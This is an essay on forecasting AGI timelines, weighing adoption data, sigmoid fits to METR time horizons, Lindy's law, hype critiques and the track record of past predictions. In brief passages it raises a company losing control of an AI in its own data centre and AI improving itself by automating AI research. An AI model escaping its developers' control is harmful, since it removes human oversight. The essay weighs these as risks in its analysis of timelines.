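In serious uses, people have to find out whether a tool is safe before they can rely on it. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a tool from Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals. The tool was supposed to warn doctors that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already spotted. This improved its score on old records but didn't help doctors treating patients.

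A better score on the same test wouldn't have exposed this fault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor decisions first and to give it more authority only as it proves reliable. Doctors seem to be doing something like this. According to their guide, most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but these uses included transcribing dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

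But the sepsis tool fits poorly with the expectation that safety concerns will slow adoption. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published its failure rate in 2021. Caution slows a technology only if somebody checks it before it spreads, and a feature that comes with software a hospital already owns can easily go unchecked until then.

### What the adoption figures show

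By May 2026 the American economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%. It may get there sooner, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle than at the start. But the survey counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its billing department around AI.

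Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. Narayanan cites estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI made those hours 25% more productive. These estimates are from 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents, and the figures are probably higher now.

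McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. These figures are based on managers' own answers, and many things affect profits. Still, if agents had already begun to replace whole departments, one would expect that share to have risen.

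According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Simple arithmetic can produce such a gap. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to make a piece of software, and AI makes that part instantaneous, the team can work at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see this repeatedly: AI speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it up, because earlier technology had already made them quick. (Some of the extra code may also be worthless, which would produce the same figures.)

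Radiology is their best-known case. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Narayanan says nobody has explained this by identifying something radiologists do better than AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. One hospital's hiring can't establish that, especially if the hospital is simply doing more scans.

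The figures for young workers are harder to reconcile with a transition that takes decades. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

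A rival explanation is that technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped taking on juniors after interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those companies. Comparing occupations within the same firm in the payroll records rules out a slump that affects everyone at a company equally, but it can't so easily rule out one that mainly affects junior programmers. If AI is responsible, it has changed one group's prospects in under four years. That would show that some of AI's effects arrive quickly, but it would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who list massive job losses in specific occupations among the risks of a normal technology.

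These figures measure how companies use AI that can't yet do most jobs, so they can't show how quickly companies would adopt AGI. They would look much the same in 2026 whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

### Why models become useful slowly

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long timelines. Rob Wiblin, who quotes him in the 80,000 Hours episode, thinks this growing gap was one reason forecasts lengthened in 2025. People stopped assuming that a model that amazed them on a screen would make much difference at work.

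Wiblin suggests that the gap may come from AI's lack of continual learning. If so, companies use AI sparingly because it isn't yet good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies would be slow to use it even if it were good enough.

These explanations lead to very different forecasts. If the obstacle is a missing ability, adoption could speed up abruptly once somebody supplies it. Patel takes this view in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), calling slow diffusion an excuse for abilities that models lack. He points out that companies hire people all the time, and argues that a true digital employee would be easier to take on because it could read a company's internal documents in minutes. Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely skeptical that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" that companies can use without the work of testing and integrating them.

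Programmers took up Claude Code within weeks of it becoming good enough, without waiting for their employers to reorganise, which supports Patel's view. Air traffic control is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. American controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not replacing it is widely known to be enormous. A more capable computer wouldn't help much, because the obstacle is institutional. People will want to keep one barrier in medical research, since no hospital should let an AI run large experiments on patients by itself, however capable it becomes.

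The speed of adoption will probably vary greatly between occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI products may become able to automate most tasks in some jobs much earlier than in others. A forecast of "decades" could then be right for the economy as a whole but badly wrong for a translator or a junior programmer.

### What doesn't have to wait for adoption

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified the limits of the argument from slow adoption. Thompson had accepted their forecast for jobs but not their relative calm about danger, and they replied that the two rest on different arguments. An attacker using AI to break into computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so slow adoption offers no protection against him. Their case for coping with misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on building up society's defences.

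They also gave AI agents more credit than they had a year before. In spring 2025 they had observed that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They criticised the experiment because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google hadn't published the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. But they still counted it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They have not changed their forecast of how fast the economy will absorb AI.

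AI research may be the most important activity that doesn't have to wait for wider adoption. A company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't need customers or a hospital's approval, and its staff already know the tools. If AI could do all of that research, it might become far more capable than people while the Census Bureau was still finding that most American firms didn't use it.

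Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, product development and adoption would still move at human speed. They also doubt that research can speed up without limit, because it needs computing power, money and real-world data, and because researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas.

Wiblin gives two more reasons to doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Most people at AI companies aren't software engineers, so unlimited free programming might speed research up only modestly before something else held it back. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The *AI 2027* team left this effect out of their first model, and including it lengthened their forecast by one to two years.

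METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up research despite these bottlenecks, but it doesn't show how far the speedup can go. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly, and they want early-warning systems for this. They had already accepted that some effects of such self-improvement might be sudden, even if widespread adoption remained slow.

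*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, when those effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the adoption figures alone. It has less force against their argument about institutions, since hospitals and courts would be slow to change whatever AI could do.

Their forecast is therefore most useful for planning for jobs and growth. A labour ministry could reasonably use it as a central estimate while preparing for a few occupations to change much sooner. It is no reason to worry less about a cyberattack, or about a company losing control of an AI in its own data centre, because neither requires anyone else to adopt the technology.

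### Forecasts as marketing

Other critics distrust forecasts of imminent AGI because of who makes them. Investors will pay more for shares in a company they believe will soon be able to automate most work. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system AGI, because their valuations may rest partly on having promised it.

The journalist Max Read points out that the term "AGI" can itself be worth money. Citing *The Information*, he reported in 2025 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Read finds AI useful for transcribing audio and is annoyed by smug blanket dismissals of it, but he objects to "AGI" because the term turns a gradual process into a single deadline that everyone must do whatever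 it takes to prepare for. In his view, that urgency mainly helps the people who have found a way to profit from it.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the charge to warnings of disaster. They argue that people who say AI may wipe out humanity advertise its power just as people who promise miracles do, and that both distract the public from the harm automation already causes. Ongweso's complaint that Newton left out the industry's finances comes from the same tradition. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a technology newsletter, argues that AI companies spend far more than they earn and need grand promises to keep investors paying.

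The essayist Freddie deBoer thinks money only partly explains the hype about AI. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he complains that journalists rely on interviewees who profit if people believe in AI. But he thinks the demand for forecasts of rapid AI progress comes from dissatisfaction with modern life and a natural tendency to believe that one's own time is the most important in history. He compares believers in imminent AGI to religious movements that expected the end of the world. He also cites the Human Genome Project, which very clever people expected to transform human life, and calls its results notoriously underwhelming.

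Visible change would persuade deBoer. He writes that cars had remade the American landscape within 25 years of going on sale to the mass market, and that anyone on a hill at night could see that a town had electricity. He asks AI's enthusiasts to show him something comparable. The demand is reasonable, but his own example of the car implies that it comes much too early. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so AI would have until 2047 to match the car. Until then, a lack of visible change can't show whether an AI revolution has failed or is just beginning.

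He also describes a future in which AI disappoints. Revenue lags, free models undercut paid ones, and companies discover that a person must still check everything AI produces. They had expected this checking to be temporary, but it turns out to be permanent, which limits how much they can save. McKinsey's flat earnings figure fits this scenario quite well, though the growth in AI companies' revenue so far does not.

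### A self-serving forecast can be true

If an executive would be equally likely to predict AGI by 2030 whether or not it was coming, his prediction carries no information. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance before hearing the prediction. She thinks he would make it 90% of the time if AGI were coming by then and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing it should raise her estimate to about 14%. If she thinks he would make it 90% of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if she believes executives are less likely to predict AGI when it is near.

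Commercial motives justify ignoring what executives say about AI progress and relying on other evidence. They also justify discounting some of that evidence, such as a company's polls of its own staff, but they have much less bearing on tests that outsiders run.

Bender and Hanna's claim that forecasts are marketing is hard to test, because it explains cheerful and frightening forecasts equally well. A narrower claim, that enthusiasm for AI is mostly hype, is easier to check, because enthusiasts' predictions should then regularly turn out too high. Wiblin cites a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by a group of forecasters with relatively short timelines. On average, they were about right on how well AI would do on tests of ability, but they greatly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached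 $30 billion. Most enthusiasts don't run companies, though, so this result isn't a reason to trust the dates that chief executives predict.

Wiblin used that result against the story that AI progress has stopped and nobody benefits, and gave four other reasons to reject it. The strongest is that the top score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. GPT-5, the supposed failure, was right on the faster trend. This rules out the claim that progress had stopped by then, but it is not evidence that AGI is near.

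He also gives an example of the falling prices that Epoch describes. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to do well on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC puzzles. A year later, it matched that performance for $11 per question.

Wiblin's own experience is weaker evidence. He uses AI for hours a day and says it recently helped him work out why his nose had been blocked for so long, but people are poor judges of how much time such tools save. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but personal impressions remain unreliable. Paying customers are better evidence that people find AI useful, though they too could overestimate how much it helps.

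Wiblin's remaining reason is a direct reply to critics such as Zitron. He says AI companies make money on each additional paying customer, unlike Uber, which once sold rides below cost to attract passengers. He gives no figures, and he acknowledges that the companies must still cover research, staff and the cost of training new models. Zitron could therefore accept Wiblin's argument and still expect some AI companies to go bankrupt.

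A bankruptcy could delay AGI, because companies can keep scaling only while investors fund them, but it wouldn't show that AGI was impossible. Wiblin thinks money could become a serious constraint by about 2032, when a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. If investors aren't convinced by then that AI can replace human labour on a massive scale, he expects noticeably slower progress.

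## How far a trend can be extended, and who bears the burden of proof

Running out of money is only one way for growth to end. Skeptics often argue more generally that nothing grows exponentially for ever. In an epidemic, the total number of cases rises slowly at first, then explosively, and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect, which makes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. If AI's abilities follow a sigmoid too, they could level off well before AI can do most intellectual work.

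Scott Alexander replied to this argument in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but points out that this needn't happen just when somebody is analysing the graph. The claim is true whether a trend will flatten next month or in thirty years, so it counts against short timelines only if it comes with an estimate of when the trend will flatten.

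### Flattening predicted too early

Alexander gives three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it carried on. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that birth rates would fall more slowly in countries where they were declining, but they have kept falling as before. The International Energy Agency kept predicting in its annual outlook that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons in early 2026, and the next model released scored far above the curve.

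Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. He also describes a trend that did flatten. The airspeed record rose as turbojets replaced propellers and ramjets replaced turbojets, with each type of engine improving until it reached its limits. By his account, ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster, and the record still stands. A forecast that extended the trend past that point would have been badly wrong.

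### The Wharton curve

The Wharton researchers were more careful than Alexander's summary suggests. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 leading models in METR's public data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve to their horizons:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

Here h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date, γ is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and d₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest. METR had also tried a sigmoid and reported an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

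The ceiling of a sigmoid is twice its height at the inflection point. The best model METR had measured by the inflection date was o3, with a horizon of about two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of around four hours. In January METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on its new set of tasks, but Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

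Part of the trouble was that they fitted the curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. On METR's January figures, predicting twice GPT-5's true horizon would count about 3,700 times as heavily in their method as predicting twice GPT-4's. A few recent models therefore determined nearly the whole curve. With logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model, which is a better way to test a claim about doubling.

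Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which treats a system's ability as the product of base ability, which comes mostly from pre-training, and reasoning ability. Each follows its own sigmoid. The best fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, gains from pre-training faded just as reasoning models arrived, so overall progress looked like a single unbroken exponential. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and flattens after the last inflection point. Under this model, progress would stop without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

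This second model stays close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until July 2026 and then flattens, so Opus 4.6 counts against it much less. Opus 4.6 was also well above METR's trend, which gives a little over five hours by February 2026 if it starts from o3's two hours in April 2025. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't easily show whether the predicted plateau has begun. The best score on Epoch's index has kept rising steadily, which is evidence against an early plateau but doesn't rule out a later one.

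Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they make a good case. In a sigmoid, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were 100 hours, a 12-hour horizon would be 12% of the way there, and a doubling time of four months would have lengthened to only about four and a half. Nobody could detect that slowdown when the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's measurements are therefore equally compatible with a ceiling well below one working month and one far above it.

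This uncertainty about the future doesn't cast doubt on the growth so far. In their re-analysis of METR's results, Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. But a good fit to past data can't show how long a trend will last.

### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to tell how far a trend will continue is to understand what produces it. A good engineer, for example, could have worked out roughly where ramjets would reach their limit. For people who don't trust anybody's model of AI progress, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process we don't understand will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He gives the example of walking past a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption within the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence if the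 last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) examines a well-known version of this reasoning by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If so, it would stand for at least another two years and eight months, but no more than another 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

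If a process has already lasted a years, Gott's reasoning gives this chance that it will last at least t more:

P = a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. P equals one half when t equals a, so the median remaining life is seven years, which would take the trend to 2033.

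Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but this can only be the median. The formula gives an infinite mean, because a few processes last so long that they outweigh all the others. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), which considers how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, notes that this happens whenever the probability of very long lifetimes falls slowly enough.

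The formula in effect assumes that half of all processes that reach any given age go on to double it. Alexander admits he doesn't know what this assumption means for AI. Squaring the survival probability would assume that only a quarter double their age, and the chance that the trend ends within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. The mean remaining life would be seven years, so this version fits the words "on average" better.

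The starting date matters even more. Alexander calls the 2019 start somewhat arbitrary, and under his own rule, a trend's age is counted from the last time it changed shape. METR's time horizon has doubled faster since 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September of that year. If the trend began then, it was only 20 months old when he wrote.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | With survival probability squared |
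|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

In this table, a trend also counts as ended if it speeds up, as METR's did in 2024. Lindy's law does not predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down.

Caves, a physicist, was astonished that Gott presented the rule as universal. He imagines knocking on a stranger's door and finding a woman's 50th birthday party. The rule gives her a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. People would reject this forecast because they know roughly how long humans live. Caves argues that learning something's age only rules out shorter lifetimes, and that the rest of the forecast must come from prior beliefs about things of that kind. To forecast how long a trend in AI will last,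 even someone who knows nothing about AI would need a view about how long technology trends usually last.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that Lindy's law can hold for things that don't get sturdier with age, so Alexander's use of it can't be dismissed on the grounds that AI progress gets harder to sustain every year. Suppose half of new trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance, and nobody can tell at first which are which. A new trend then has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. If it survives for seven years, it is almost certainly one of the durable kind, and its chance of ending in the next year is only about 5.5%. The estimate falls because observers have learned which kind of trend it probably is, even though the trend itself hasn't become sturdier. Ord finds that the effect can appear even when the risk rises with age, as long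 as people are unsure how large the risk is. Once they have a good idea of when a constraint will start to bind, they should use that instead of Lindy's law.

### Trends without causes

Yarrow Bouchard thinks nobody should extend a trend without explaining it. In the discussion under Schubert's essay, Bouchard gives the example of a driver stepping on the accelerator. If the car kept speeding up at the same rate, it would eventually pass the speed of light, but nobody predicts this, because people know what makes cars go and what limits them. *The Economist* made a similar joke with a graph that extrapolated to the first 14-bladed razor.

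Bouchard also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that anyone who predicts that a trend will continue must give a "hard-to-vary" account of its cause. An account is hard to vary if changing its details would stop it from explaining the facts. Without one, Deutsch says, "you're being told a wizard did it". Bouchard calls such forecasts "mysticism".

This goes too far, since Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring patterns without knowing what caused them. Bouchard also points out that nobody can predict a share price by extending its graph, but markets are a special case. If traders could see that a share was going to rise, they would buy it and the price would jump at once. Nothing similar stops a technology from improving at a predictable rate.

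The objection is much stronger when the question is how long a trend will last, since people can't tell when an unexplained pattern is about to break. The growth of solar power had a cause that people could study. Panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, and cheaper panels sell better. This gave analysts a reason to doubt that installations were about to level off, and Lindy's law could not have given them one.

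Deutsch's demand applies equally to skeptics. Anyone who predicts that AI's abilities or revenue will level off by 2028 also needs to name a cause. Bouchard says that whether the line will keep rising "is not in the chart", and if that is right, the chart can't be used to dismiss a continued rise either.

### The inputs behind the trend

AI's progress has a causal explanation, though parts of it are vague. Companies buy more chips and the electricity to run them, investors provide the money, and a growing number of researchers find better ways to use these resources. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, forecasters who study these inputs think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why scaling works.

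Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours adds that companies have repeatedly found a new input to scale when gains from the last one faded. For this reason, he said he wasn't very confident in his own January 2026 explanation of why progress might slow. His account closely resembles Ge and colleagues' second model, in which one sigmoid takes over from another. They disagree only about what to expect next, and Ge and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether another breakthrough is coming.

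When AI progress seemed to speed up that February, Wiblin saw no sign that companies had found a new input. He thought it more likely that many small gains were compounding, such as better-chosen training data, more efficient reinforcement learning, and extra thinking time for the questions that most needed it. Researchers had also told him that he had understated the importance of reinforcement learning. Older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, and reinforcement learning had raised that limit to several hours.

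By Deutsch's standard, "companies will find something else to scale" is a weak explanation because it would fit nearly any amount of progress. The growth of physical inputs is a better explanation because people can count chips and power stations and use the count to estimate a date.

Wiblin calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period for AGI. So far, AI companies have expanded quickly by taking over chips, electricity and technical staff that used to serve other purposes. If their use of these resources keeps growing at the current rate, by 2032 they will be using a huge share of the total, and there won't be much left to take over.

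A hypothetical example shows how abrupt the slowdown could be. Suppose AI uses 10% of the world's advanced chips, its use triples every year, and total production grows by 20% a year. AI's share would reach 25% after one year and 63% after two, and during the third year AI would be using every chip. After that, its supply could grow by only 20% a year. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, yearly progress from added computing power would fall to about a sixth of its earlier rate. Better methods could make up some of the difference, especially if AI helps to find them.

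Wiblin thinks AGI would almost certainly still arrive after such a slowdown, but it would take longer while manufacturers built more factories and made each chip more efficient.

On Wiblin's account, the risk that the trend will end is fairly low now and highest around 2030. Under Lindy's law, the risk instead falls over time. A seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next year and, if it lasts another five years, a chance of under 8% of ending in the sixth. Wiblin's account is more useful here because it rests on something people know about AI and can check each year against the supply of chips.

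A shortage of inputs would also affect some forecasts much more than others. Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling only every seven months, it will reach one working month in May 2028, before inputs are likely to run short. The shortage therefore matters little to a forecast of AGI in 2028, but someone who expects AGI in 2034 has to explain how progress will continue after inputs slow down. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could take much longer.

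### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Some skeptics name a cause that would stop the trend even if inputs kept growing. They think language models will fall short of AGI however much companies spend, and that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a different basic design. Yann LeCun expects the new design to use deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) but not language models. Marcus asked in 2022 whether AI needed a paradigm shift and answered "Probably so." He expects the new design to combine deep learning with something else. Many people conclude from such views that AGI is too far off to worry about.

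Alexander attacks that last step in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which he also published in May 2026. He applies Lindy's law to the time since earlier advances. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years earlier, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years. The law also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be less than a third of the time elapsed, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and just over five for one like deep learning. Even someone convinced that language models are a dead end should therefore see a 25% chance of the necessary breakthrough by about 2029 or 2031, depending on how big it must be.

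He expects a new design to take effect quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. He also argues that they won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. If so, extending today's trend could give roughly the right date for AGI even if language models never reach it.

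The calculation is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm won't arrive in their lifetime, but it is a poor argument for short timelines, because it gives a 75% chance that the breakthrough takes longer than three to five years, and its median dates are 2035 and 2042. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, Lindy's law would have given 1985 as the median date for the next landmark.

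Alexander regards these estimates as an upper bound, because far more people work on AI research now than before, and AI may soon do research itself. But he also says that companies neglect new paradigms for as long as language models keep improving, which would make the wait longer. He doesn't explain why the first effect should be larger.

His least supported claim is that progress would resume at the same rate. The switch to reasoning models in 2024 went roughly as he describes, but companies built those models on top of existing language models. A system like LeCun's, which would learn largely from video, couldn't simply reuse a language model's weights and might start a long way behind. A successor may also fail to appear, as happened after ramjets. And if progress stalls because chips and money have run short, a new design will help only if it needs less of them. Investors who had just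 watched language models fall short of AGI might not fund a second attempt.

Skeptics who argue that AGI needs a new paradigm can't conclude that AGI is far off without a view about how quickly people will find one. Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks AGI needs a new paradigm but doesn't conclude that it is far off.

### Who has to give reasons

At the end of his essay on sigmoids, Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. They can offer a model of AI progress, with figures for data centres and algorithms and an explanation of where earlier models went wrong. If they don't, he thinks they are treating AI as a mystery and should explain why they don't use Lindy's law. Schubert similarly puts the burden on those who expect AI revenue growth to slow dramatically, whereas Bouchard puts it on anyone who extends the trend.

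They disagree because they compare AI with different sets of past cases, or reference classes. Alexander compares it with trends that outlasted predictions of their end. Bouchard compares it with companies such as Tesla, which grew extremely fast for a few years without taking over the world economy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. AI resembles the cases in all three classes, and there is no neutral way to decide which class should come first. The choice of reference class therefore largely determines the default position before anyone has looked at the evidence about AI itself.

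The burden of proof is easier to assign one claim at a time. For today's trend to lead to AGI by 2030, it has to continue until then, and the abilities it measures have to amount to AGI by that point. Alexander's challenge concerns only the first of these. Someone who says that METR's trend will break within two years should give a reason, and so should someone who says that a one-month horizon on software tasks would mean AI could do most office work. Lindy's law, applied to a seven-year-old trend, gives a 64% chance that the trend lasts until spring 2030. Two readers who accept that figure can still reach different estimates for AGI. One who thinks there is a 30% chance that this would be enough for AGI ends up at about 19%, and one who thinks the chance is 5% ends up at about 3%.

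Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how quickly people will adopt AI, so their argument doesn't need the trend to break. Alexander's challenge therefore doesn't apply to them, though they still have to defend their claims about adoption.

A court needs a burden of proof because it has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. A forecaster can give a probability instead, such as 20%. The chances that the trend ends within two years, calculated above with different starting dates and different versions of Lindy's law, range from 18% to 79%. Even at these extremes, the less likely outcome has about a one-in-five chance. An economist who gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and an engineer who gives it 95% must both be relying on more than a default, and each should be able to say what that is.

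## What past forecasts, expert surveys and open bets show

One way to judge today's confident forecasts is to check how earlier ones turned out. Most of the earlier ones can't be scored because they give no date or don't define the key term. Among the rest, getting the date wrong is different from getting the direction of change wrong. Someone who predicts the right change three years too early has made a mistake, but a government that ignored the prediction could still end up unprepared.

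### Believers who named a date

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is probably the most famous failed forecast, and people often misquote it. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. He said people should stop training radiologists immediately.

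Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in November 2026. Whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists depends on the kind of scan, but hospitals still want radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employs many more than it did in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his claim about scans, but his advice about training was wrong about the direction as well, since demand for radiologists grew while the software improved.

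In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed that September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. So eight months after the deadline, Amodei's own company may still have been short of 90%, and most others were presumably further behind. (In October 2025 he had said that the forecast was already true inside Anthropic, so he was probably counting more generously than the company did later.)

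But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who dismissed the forecast as marketing and planned for a share of 10% would have been much further from the actual figure than someone who believed it. The share of code is also a poor guide to the share of jobs. Amodei added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the *AI 2027* team found that the quantities they had forecast for 2025, such as benchmark scores, had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The scenario, published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the coder would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

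A delay of one year is small compared with the gap between 2028 and 2050. However, the team graded its own predictions, and some of the descriptive ones were easy, since many programmers in 2024 already expected AI agents to get better at coding. The scenario's predicted date for its central event, AI taking over AI research, hasn't arrived yet.

Readers also disagree about what *AI 2027* predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026) explains that the team's scenarios describe the most likely story, and that people who later hear the medians "get confused and mad that they're different". For example, the team forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the model the team published that winter, the most likely date was 2027 or 2028, but the median was 2029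 or 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, points out on Astral Codex Ten that he said at the time there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as the story. This is a good defence against the charge of bad faith, but the team should still have expected people to judge the forecast by the year in its title.

### Forecasts that keep slipping

A skeptical forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, compares AGI forecasters to Elon Musk, who has repeatedly announced self-driving cars and then moved the date. The writer complains that the *AI 2027* forecast moved to 2028 and then 2029, and that the Metaculus forecast went from 2030 to 2033 in under a year. The writer also grants that there is nothing wrong with revising a forecast, and that it's hard to say when reasonable adjustments become the same mistake repeated.

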